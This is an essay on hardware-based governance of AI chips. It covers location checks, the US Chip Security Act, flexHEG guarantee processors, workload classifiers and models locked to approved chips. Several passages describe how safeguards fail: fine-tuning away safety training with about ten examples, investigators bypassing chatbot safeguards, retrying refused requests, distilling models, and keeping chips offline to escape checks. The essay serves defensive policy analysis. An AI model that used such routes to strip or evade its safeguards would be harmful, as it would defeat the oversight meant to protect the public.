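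A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't reply to a location check. A regulator can't tell from the missing reply whether the chip is broken, in storage, or running offline. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so a missing reply doesn't prove a crime. The regulator can treat it as a reason to investigate, but a location check by itself doesn't stop the chip from running.

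### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require checks of this general kind. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six others, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the case as the decisive trigger for the vote.

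Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November 2026 the Senate's version contained it, as reported in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final version. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. When she reported this, the Act was likely to become law, but negotiators had not yet released the final text and Congress still had to pass it.

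The amendment that Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June 2026 shows in detail what the law may contain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or another country that the department names. Permitted methods include replies to a landmark server, periodic audits at the customer's site, and regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips.

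This text of the bill leaves out consumer hardware, as reported. It excludes chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and requires the department to keep revising its definition so that it covers only data-centre products. The exclusion matters because the United States has required permission to export some consumer graphics cards since October 2023, so a bill that simply adopted the export list could have covered them. Eastland's sources say that negotiators changed the bill very little, so the final text probably keeps the exclusion.

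The June text also excludes chips inside the United States. The department is not allowed to interpret it as an order to require a kill switch, a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area, or a location system that needs new hardware. The department can waive the requirements if they would burden American competitiveness too much, but it must notify Congress 30 days beforehand. The law would help officials discover that a chip has gone to China, but it would not provide for operating licences or make a missing chip stop working.

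### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible, at least for customers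 who cooperate.

Some critics object to these controls in principle. The blogger struct (2024) compares the RAND and CNAS schemes to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games to control what buyers do with them. In both cases the lock is inside the buyer's machine and works against the buyer. CNAS acknowledges a worse precedent, the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a back door to let officials read private data. CNAS answers that a licence or a distance check needs no secret access to the owner's work. That is true of the designs described here, though owners would still have to trust the issuer not to refuse renewals for political reasons. Mistakes could also harm honest users, since a network fault can make a chip appear to have moved.

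Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the audits need only be "periodic". Owners can prepare for audits they expect, so she argues for inspections at random or very short notice. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. Rehman also notes that the 2025 bill gave the department 180 days to require the mechanisms, half the time allowed in the later text.

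### A person with a stolen chip

Suppose a criminal steals a server from a university in Spain, and its H100 chips need licences to operate. If the university reports the theft, the issuer lists the chips' device numbers and refuses them further licences. Chips with Petrie's off-switches lose their allowance when unplugged, so they would not work for the thief at all. If the design preserves the allowance, the thief can use whatever remains, which could be enough for a large propaganda campaign if the last licence was for a day or more. Either way, the chips soon become worthless, which would also discourage theft, as similar locks do on phones.

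If nobody reports the loss of a chip, the licence issuer has no reason to refuse renewals. A thief would still need a way to obtain them, which is easy if the chips request renewals automatically and possible if an employee of the university helps. Owners may also fail to notice a loss, or may have been dishonest from the start. CNAS says that anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, whereas investigators may take years to expose it. If such a company buys a chip and passes it on, the records still show a lawful owner. CNAS therefore thinks that on-chip controls need a system to track who owns each data-centre chip.

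Location checks would add some protection if the issuer renewed a licence only when the chip had recently replied to a check. A thief who kept the chip offline would then get no new licence. But if the thief connected it somewhere else in Spain, the reply would look normal, because the check only places the chip within a circle that includes both the university and the thief. Under the Chip Security Act alone, the theft would not count as diversion to a destination of concern.

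Licences would stop a thief from using a stolen chip if the theft is known and the chip requires a licence. The H100s and V100s already in use do not require one, and a firmware update adding the requirement would affect only the chips whose owners installed it.

### A person who rents a chip

A cloud company can meet every requirement above by buying its chips lawfully, keeping them where it says they are and renewing their licences on time. But when a customer rents a chip to run an open-weight model, neither the licence nor the location check shows who the customer is. The company would have to find that out itself.

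Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, are the usual proposal. In Ansari's version for computing, the provider would verify the customer's identity and stated purpose and, for a company, who owns and runs it. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that providers could also add up the hours each customer uses and raise a warning when the total approaches a legal limit. They point out that providers could do this without looking at the customer's data or programs.

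The 2023 US executive order that set the reporting threshold for large training runs also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Recent rules focus on China. When the government loosened its restrictions on some advanced chips, it made exporters' licences conditional on checks of the buyer. The buyer must document downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply "significant computing power" to companies based in China and some other countries. A person who rents one chip is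 far below that level, and also far below the 2023 order's threshold for reporting clusters, which was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

Checking every customer, however small, would catch some people. A provider that compares names with sanctions lists could turn away a known member of a terrorist organisation who registers under their real name. Ansari considers the checks technically simple for a single provider but hard to coordinate, because a customer refused by one company can go to another company or another country, or split the work between several. Customers can also evade the check with a false identity or a shell company, and someone with no criminal record who is planning a first attack would pass under their own name.

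Identity checks may be more useful after a tip-off. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used and for how long. If those records included a verified name, the police could find out whether a suspect had rented computing power, and the company could close the account. These steps depend on the company's records and cooperation rather than on the chip.

### A person with a home computer

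None of these controls affects an individual who runs an open-weight model on a gaming card. The June text of the Chip Security Act does not cover the card, wherever its owner lives. Even if the card could respond to a location server, the owner could disconnect the machine from the internet.

Supporters of on-chip controls have mostly chosen to focus on data-centre chips. CNAS would use licences primarily on those chips, and would consider limited mechanisms on consumer cards only if export rules cover them in future. It suggests, for example, restricting how fast gaming cards can exchange data with each other, so that nobody can build a large training cluster from them. That would not affect a person whose model fits on one card.

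If a government did extend licences to gaming cards, the issuer would have to decide whether to renew them for millions of owners, most of whom want to play games. It could refuse when a card is reported stolen, but it would have no reason to refuse someone who bought a card in a shop and has told no one about a planned attack.

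## A processor that checks what an AI chip is asked to do

Operating licences and location checks do not detect what a chip computes. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a second processor beside each AI chip to examine the chip's work and block anything that broke a set of rules. Because the second processor could read the chip's data and instructions, it would be more likely than a licence to detect harmful use.

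### How the guarantee processor would work

David Dalrymple, a researcher also known as davidad, developed the original idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, sets two requirements. Owners must have no practical way to bypass the check, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The people who make the rules must also be able to change them without changing the hardware. The memo estimated that convincing prototypes could be ready by the end of 2025.

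ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned a longer report in three parts, which appeared in April 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design that works like this:

1. The maker seals the AI chip and its memory in one enclosure, together with a smaller guarantee processor. Data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass the guarantee processor, which can also see some of what happens inside the chip.
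2. The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules. It checks whether a piece of work complies and blocks the work if it does not.
3. The processor signs records of what the chip has done, much as in remote attestation. It can also encrypt results so that only a chosen recipient can read them.
4. Changing the rules takes a firmware update that the right parties have signed. They could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. The chip could stop working unless it received an update every three months, for example, so that owners could not keep old rules for ever.
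5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. It could also blow many microscopic fuses and ruin the chip.

The records could, for example, count the computation used to train a model. Suppose three chips train a model together and perform 2, 3 and 4 × 10²³ operations. Each guarantee processor signs a receipt for its chip's share and attaches it to the intermediate result, and the next processor adds up the receipts, for a total of 9 × 10²³. If the rules set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the processors would block any further step that took the total over it. The developer could also give a regulator a signed statement that the model took less than 10²⁴ operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

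An owner could use the system only to prove things to others, without having it enforce any rules, but that would not stop a terrorist. Petrie and colleagues therefore present enforcement as the answer where deterrence fails, as with terrorist organisations that are indifferent to punishment.

### How soon it could exist

The design is still at an early stage. According to *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and an early prototype worked in a demonstration the same month. But the post says that the technology was not ready for deployment and that nobody was actively working on a flexHEG project. In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG as technically plausible but still in need of research. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if another processor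 had to handle all its traffic.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list 25 design goals, one of which is readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimate that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others, counting from the day manufacturers start work. Adding the processor to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and the older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

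This estimate is too short for individuals, because a chip too old for frontier development is still useful to one person. The Nvidia V100, which could run almost all of Puri's simulated campaigns, dates from 2017. The proposal would probably also exempt consumer chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors to existing machines to save time. The most promising place is the network card, which connects a server to other servers, because companies can already swap one maker's card for another's. All the traffic between servers in a large training run goes through these cards. A person running a model on a single machine doesn't need that traffic, so a guarantee processor in the network card could check less of that person's work unless it also read the chip's memory, which some cards can do.

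### Which rules would affect one person

The table lists the main rules against misuse that a guarantee processor could enforce, according to the report, and their likely effect on someone who has a single chip and a downloaded model.

| Rule | What the processor checks | Effect on one person |
|---|---|---|
| No large training runs without permission | The computation that has gone into a model | Almost none |
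| No operation without a valid licence | The signature and expiry of the licence | Stops the chip if the issuer has a reason to refuse |
| No operation away from trusted landmarks | How fast a landmark replies | Stops a chip that someone has moved far enough |
| Approved models only | Whether the model and its safeguards are on a list | Potentially large |
| No risky biological data | Whether the data match a known type | Limited to some scientific work |

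The limit on training has little effect on someone who downloads a model. Even adapting the model usually takes less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train it, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. A model from outside the system would also come without receipts, so the guarantee processor would have no record of how much computation produced it.

Licences have the weakness, described in the previous section, that an issuer needs a reason to refuse one. FlexHEG could weaken them further. Petrie and colleagues worry that licence issuers would have too much power over chip owners, so they suggest fallback rules for a chip whose licence has expired. These rules would still allow small-scale work if the chip could confirm that it was not part of a large cluster. Petrie and colleagues argue that restricting very small computations is "practically always largely futile", because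 people with bad intentions can always find some unrestricted computing power. A thief might therefore be able to keep using a single chip after its licence expired.

The rule allowing only approved models would constrain an individual most. The chip would run only models that an authority had already accepted, so it would not need to recognise harmful use. However, this approach depends on keeping powerful models away from chips that lack the rule.

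### Why a chip cannot see malice

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think a set of rules probably could not simply detect malicious use and prevent it, because "maliciousness" is "not an intrinsic property of the computation itself". It more often depends on what someone does with the result.

In their example, a bank's security team and a thief run the same open-weight model with the same settings, and ask it the same question to find flaws in a program the bank uses. The two chips perform the same multiplications and produce the same list of flaws. The security team repairs the flaws and the thief uses one to break in, but both do so after the chips have finished their work.

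A detector that looks only at the computation must give the same result whenever the computation is the same, however fast its processor or good its sensors, so blocking the thief also means blocking the bank. A rule against searching for flaws would also have stopped the defenders who used Claude Mythos Preview to find them. Lennart Heim has similarly argued that no hardware mechanism can separate good AI from bad AI.

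The example is a hard case, though, and some harmful requests do reveal their purpose, such as one for a ransom note addressed to a hospital or for help with an attack on a named school. A processor that could read the text might block requests like these, which would stop some careless people. But users decide what to write, and someone who leaves out the school's name may end up asking a question that a caretaker or a fire inspector could also ask.

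People who judge the purpose of a request usually rely on information outside it, such as who is asking, what they did recently and whether they own the system they want to test. A cloud company knows some of this. Aarne and Petrie mention that a trusted third party could supply the missing context to the chip. They add that this would give the third party great power, since it could in effect decide whose work may run.

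More context would also undo one of the design's main attractions, which is that it protects owners from surveillance. In Dalrymple's original version, the chip would enforce the rules without sending any information to an authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it. The chip would therefore have no information beyond the computation itself. Petrie and colleagues have since given up part of the privacy aim, partly because malicious intent cannot be observed on a chip. They still want the system's basic functions to work without reporting to anyone.

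### Where blocking a kind of work could help

A guarantee processor could still block a whole category of work for everyone except those with permission. Petrie and colleagues say that it can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computations differ technically. Large training runs differ from other work in this way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some particularly risky biological data might too, and that detectors simple enough to run on the guarantee processor might find it.

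They do not describe such a detector, but one might work for genetic data, for example. A DNA sequence is a long string of only four letters, A, C, G and T, a pattern that almost never appears in ordinary writing. A detector could recognize that a chip was processing DNA and compare the sequence with a list of those from known pathogens. It would first have to decode the numbers that the model's software uses in place of letters, which may differ from one program to another. It would also miss any dangerous sequence that was not on the list.

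Purpose matters here too, since a vaccine laboratory studies the same pathogens as a person who wants to release one. But few laboratories need to process the most dangerous sequences, and a government could identify and license them. Blocking everyone else would do society little harm. Programmers everywhere, by contrast, search for software flaws every day. How well a category rule works therefore depends partly on how many honest people need the work it blocks.

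The rule would also cover only one route to a biological weapon. It might stop someone from using a specialised biology model, which takes sequences as its input. The detector would not flag a person who asks a chatbot in plain English how to grow or store a pathogen, because that request contains no sequence.

### What workload classifiers can recognise

Category rules require the processor to identify what kind of work the chip is doing. Researchers have made good progress on this because different kinds of work leave different physical traces.

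Training has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and predicts what comes next. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change each weight to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, and the chip's power use and memory traffic follow a different pattern than during inference.

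The common claim that classifiers can spot AI training with 95 percent accuracy goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues. It cites a test of classifiers on records from a research computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which are the kind of data that cloud companies already collect. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), the labelled jobs all used one of ten neural-network models, so the classifiers were telling different kinds of AI work apart, not picking out AI training from everything else a data centre does. Heim and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to frontier models in commercial data centres, and Ansari points out that the users in such tests had no reason to hide anything.

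Newer studies test ways to detect directly whether a chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine measurements Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. In tests of 162 different tasks on nine types of chip, including gaming cards and a laptop processor, the classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training. Detection was much less reliable for some deliberately disguised training. The method also needs hardware that stops owners from forging the measurements, and a guarantee processor might do this.

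An inspector could measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe round the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise in its update phase, when the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that an inspector would need physical access to the chip and probably a permanent presence on the site, which rules out using the method in private homes.

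Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for a method that works even if nobody can trust the computer or the chip. A remote checker sends the chip a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation and measures how long the solution takes to arrive. If the chip is busy with something else, the solution arrives late. In their tests, a language model with 7 billion weights running at the same time delayed the solution more than a small one did.

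In another version, the checker first stores a large block of random data in the chip's memory, then requests, at an unpredictable moment, a result that depends on all of it. An owner who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work has to fetch it over a slower connection, and the checker can detect the delay. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. The method shows that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not what the chip is doing. It also requires the owner to let the puzzles reach the chip.

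The classifiers in these studies identify the type of work but not its purpose. If someone at home adapted an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, a good classifier would report training, just as it would for a hobbyist teaching the model to write like a favourite novelist. If another person has already published an altered copy, the user only needs inference, which would be classified as the same kind of work as answering a homework question or translating a text. Even training and inference may become harder to tell apart, since Ansari expects them to look more alike as the technology develops.

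Classifiers are more useful when a cloud company can compare their results with what the customer said they would run. Heim and colleagues suggest that companies ask customers to declare this in advance. If a customer declares a weather simulation and the classifier detects a language model, the company can ask why. But a customer can truthfully declare that they are running a chatbot without saying what they will ask it.

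### False alarms when attackers are rare

A guarantee processor might examine the text as well as the type of work. Petrie and Aarne list the AI chip's memory among the things the processor could read. The text passes through this memory as numbers, which the processor could translate back into words if it had the model's vocabulary. It could then run a text classifier on those words, as the companies that run chatbots can on their own servers.

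The guarantee processor would be small, however. As a useful size, Petrie and Aarne suggest enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Computation per token grows in proportion to the number of weights. If the chip was fully occupied with a model of 27 billion weights, a text classifier on the guarantee processor could keep up only if it had no more than about

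27 billion ÷ 192 ≈ 140 million weights.

A classifier of that size could probably interpret much less than the model it was checking. The AI chip could run a larger classifier itself, but this would slow down every owner's work.

Even a very accurate classifier would give mostly false alarms, because so few queries are malicious. As an invented example, suppose that people send a billion queries a day to models on chips with this control, and that 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would flag 99 malicious queries and about a million harmless ones each day.

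- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 99 ÷ 1,000,099 ≈ 0.01 percent

About one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Published accuracy figures can hide this effect. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4 percent of the classifier's training alarms were correct, but their figures imply that slightly more than half of the test samples were training. If only one in a thousand had been, about 3 percent of the classifier's alarms would have been correct.

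A company that runs a chatbot can work through many false alarms. If employees spent a minute on each of the million, the company would need about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. But it could first run a second automatic check using other information, such as the customer's earlier requests and payment details. If that check cleared 99.9 percent of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain, and two or three employees could read them in a day. They could then close an account or call the police.

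When a chip is offline, no employee can review the processor's alarms as they occur. The chip's owner may have disconnected it from the internet, and flexHEG's basic functions are meant to work without a connection anyway. If the chip saved its alarms, someone would have to come and collect them. The processor therefore has to act on its own, and it can only let the work continue, refuse the request or disable the chip.

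Refusing the request might be tolerable. A person who asked 100 harmless questions a day would be wrongly refused about once every ten days, although Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare. But a malicious user who is refused also knows that the request failed and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

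Disabling the chip would stop the attempts, but in the example it would also shut down up to a million honest owners' machines every day. The processor might do better by counting alarms and acting only when there were many. A typical owner would have about three false alarms a month, while a person who asked 20 malicious questions in an evening would set off about 20. This would work well if false alarms were spread randomly among owners.

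Counting alarms probably wouldn't separate attackers from legitimate users, because security testers, toxicologists and crime novelists also ask suspicious questions all the time. A reviewer could telephone a toxicologist's employer, but the guarantee processor has no way to find out who the user is.

### What result would change the assessment

Researchers have not yet shown that a chip's activity can reveal what the chip is being used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, lists two related questions as unsolved. The first is whether cloud companies could use the data they already collect to tell that an inference workload involves malicious cyberactivity. The second is whether a classifier that did this would keep working when customers tried to mislead it.

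A positive answer for cloud companies would help with rented chips. A guarantee processor on a chip in a private home would have to reach the same result without customer records. Petrie and colleagues say their proposal rests partly on the hope that researchers will understand AI systems well enough to describe the technical differences between acceptable and unacceptable uses.

The processor will always give identical computations the same verdict, so its best chance of telling attackers from security testers is in longer tasks. A single question about a software flaw reveals little about the asker's purpose, but models now also carry out long tasks by themselves. The record of a whole task might show the model scanning one organisation after another, or copying files that a tester would leave alone. If attackers' records regularly differed from testers' in ways that neither could easily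 avoid, a processor that saw the whole task might be able to tell them apart.

A convincing study would compare attackers with honest people who do the same kind of work, such as professional security testers, rather than with average users. It would give the classifier only the data available to a guarantee processor, and it would tell the attackers about the classifier and let them adapt. The false alarm rate would also have to be extremely low. In the example of a billion queries, for half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless query in ten million, one ten-thousandth of the rate assumed in the example.

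## Models that run only on approved chips

A chip cannot tell the bank's security team from the thief, because both ask the same model the same question. The flexHEG designers also propose a control that does not require telling them apart, which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. The developer of a powerful model would encrypt its weights so that only approved chips could run it, and only with its safeguards switched on. People could use the model privately on their own machines but would never have a copy they could alter or pass on.

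Someone can escape an operating licence or a location check by using a chip that lacks one. An old graphics card couldn't run a locked model, though, because only approved chips can decrypt its weights. Coverage therefore depends on which models are locked rather than which chips have controls. The lock achieves little if the person can download an unlocked model that is nearly as good.

### How the lock works

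Nvidia's data-centre chips already support most of the steps, which companies use to protect their property and their customers' data. Suppose a hospital wants to run a company's model on its own server, so that patients' records never leave the building. In the design that Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes, the process goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a secret key and supplies them with the program that will run them. In controlled deployment, this program would include the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The hospital can store the files, but without the key the weights are unreadable.
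2. The hospital starts the program in a trusted execution environment on approved hardware. The hardware takes fingerprints of the firmware and the program as they load, and signs them, as in remote attestation.
3. A key-release service compares the fingerprints with those the developer has approved. If the hospital's staff have removed the filter, the fingerprints do not match and the service withholds the key.
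4. If everything matches, the service sends the key into the protected environment, where the hardware decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. Doctors send questions and receive answers. The hospital's administrators can switch the machine off, but they cannot read the weights or the key. The developer has no access to the hospital's records.

The key can also go to one device in advance. *Tessera* (2026), a design for AI devices outside data centres, gives each device a private key, burned into its fuses, and a matching public key. For each device the developer prepares a small file:

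sealed key = encrypt(model key and fingerprint of the approved app, using the device's public key)

Only the device with the matching private key can open the file. If the owner copies everything to another computer, that computer cannot recover the model key. The model key has 256 bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, far too many to guess, so an attacker would have to attack the device or its software.

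*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that protected inference runs almost as fast as ordinary inference after changes to software and settings.

### Who judges the request

The key-release service checks whether a particular program is running on a genuine chip. This is much easier than detecting malicious use because it does not depend on who the user is or what they plan to do.

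In controlled deployment, the model and the filter supplied with it still have to screen each request, as they do in a commercial chatbot. The developer's filter could be far larger than a classifier on the guarantee processor, because it would run on the AI chip and use computing power only when someone used that model. It would still have to treat the bank and the thief alike when they made the same request.

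The main benefit of locking a model to approved chips is that users could not change its weights, and so could not retrain it to remove its safeguards. Removing them from an open-weight model is cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safety training. It also cites the British AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can do this within minutes.

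### The case for wider access

Petrie and colleagues think controlled deployment could let developers offer powerful models in countries and to customers they do not fully trust, while guaranteeing those customers privacy. They accept that controls on computing power can usually govern only the most advanced AI development, and that intelligence services would still have to look for terrorists. But they see this scheme as a possible exception, because if a model never left the protected chips, the rules could apply to a very large number of users.

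Two of the flexHEG designers, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, make the case to policymakers in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They argue that governments must now choose between leaving AI use unsupervised and supervising it so closely that nobody has any privacy. They say that if exporters sold tamper-proof chips together with models that run only on them, the safeguards would stay in place "regardless of where or how the model is used", and officials would not have to read users' questions.

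Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned with countries that cannot train their own models. He cites a count of only 39 countries with public cloud regions, of which 30 offer graphics chips. Open-weight models give the other countries a way to use advanced AI without depending on foreign providers. He argues that restricting such models would push people towards suppliers and machines that nobody supervises. He would rather let weights circulate widely and put the checks in the hardware, starting with three rules:

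- Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only in attested copies, so that nobody could duplicate them without permission.
- Chips would report regularly that they comply with the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they did not.

Gomes admits that older chips would stay outside the system for years, but he compares this with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out gases that damage the ozone layer and worked despite a long transition. The comparison suits model weights less well, because every tonne of gas kept out of the air reduces the damage, while one unprotected copy of the weights can supply everyone.

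His second rule also conflicts with his own definition of an open-weight model as one that other people can download, run and adapt. People could run a locked model but not adapt it freely. A developer could allow retraining inside the protected environment, but Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could retrain only through OpenAI's service. The developer would therefore have to forbid retraining, or check every customer's training data and test each retrained model. Controlled deployment gives users more freedom than a chatbot account but less than open release.

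### Misuse that nobody sees

Locking a model to approved chips keeps people from removing its safeguards, but it does not make those safeguards harder to bypass. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards on four chatbots without changing the weights, and a locked model with the same safeguards would have the same weaknesses.

Privacy would make these weaknesses easier to exploit, because no company would notice a user who kept trying different wordings on a private machine. If someone publishes a wording that works, it works on every locked copy until the owners install a new version. The developer could force them to update by setting the key-release service to reject the old version, but only if the machines have to reconnect.

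A user could also copy some of the model's abilities by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists defending against this as an unsolved problem. A company can limit how many answers each customer receives. The sealed program on a private machine could impose a limit too, but one person might own several machines.

### One leak is enough

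A person who defeats an operating licence gains the use of one chip, but a person who extracts the weights from one device can post them online, and anyone can then run them on ordinary chips without the safeguards. The developer can refuse to send that device any more keys, but it cannot recall the copies. This is an example of Petrie's general point about computer security, that a defender has to stop every attack because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

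It therefore matters less that terrorists have fewer resources than governments. They would not need the skill to open a chip, because they could wait for someone else to do it and then download the result.

The risk grows with the number of devices. If each of n devices has a chance p of a breach, and the breaches are independent, then

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100,000 devices and a chance of 1 in 100,000 for each,

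1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

so a leak is more likely than not, even though each device is very secure. The table shows how the result changes with other invented numbers.

| Devices | Chance of a breach per device | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 percent |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 63 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.9 percent |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 percent |

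Real breaches would not be independent, because the devices would share a design. One newly discovered flaw might let attackers breach all of them, and if nobody found a flaw, all of them would stay secure. The risk would then depend less on the total number of devices than on how many skilled attackers could get a device to experiment on. The formula would overstate the risk for a developer that supplied only a few well-known customers, and it might understate the risk for one that sold to the public.

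The formula also counts every breach as a public leak. A government that extracted a rival's model might keep it secret. If only half of the successful attackers published the weights, the chance of publication in the main example would fall from 63 to 39 percent.

A lock that eventually fails may still be useful, because it needs to hold only until models without a lock are just as capable. Recently, they have caught up in about three to seven months. If each device's 1 in 100,000 chance of a leak is spread evenly over a five-year life, the chance of a leak from 100,000 devices in the first six months is about 10 percent.

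Developers who want the strongest protection keep the weights in very few places. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would confine them to isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, with no direct network connection between enclaves at different sites. If ten such sites each had the same chance of a breach as the devices above, the chance of a breach at one or more of them would be about 1 in 10,000. Guarded buildings should also be harder to break into than a machine in a customer's office, although they would attract more determined attackers.

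### Compared with a model on its developer's servers

Developers that keep a model on their own servers can use many other controls. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed 20 of them, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. At least one major provider already uses commercial building blocks for 15 of the 20, including filters on answers, limits on each customer's use and procedures for suspending accounts. Ansari rated the controls himself. A second person who rated seven of them agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

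These ratings show only that the products exist, so Ansari also judged whether each control would stop adversaries with different abilities and roles. He considered 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against the most capable users. None was adequate against a state-level organisation that hosted the model itself, because most of the controls rely on the host to keep honest records and leave the filters on.

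A person who runs an open-weight model at home is also its host. That person has far fewer resources than a state but does not need more, because an unlocked model comes with no outside filter to defeat and no account to lose. Ansari also found that retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can survive if someone other than the user runs the platform, which is not the case at home.

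Controlled deployment is meant to work without the host's cooperation, because the key-release service can withhold the key from a host who has changed the model or its filter. Ansari estimates that this kind of attestation is two or three years from general use. The hardware exists, but none of the four companies offers it through its ordinary service for running models. He considers it adequate against a host with moderate resources and partly effective against a state, which might steal the keys that the signatures depend on.

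Running a model on a company's server protects better against an individual than running it on a locked private machine, because the company can also watch accounts and has fewer copies to guard. A locked machine still protects better than releasing the model openly.

### Versions that already work

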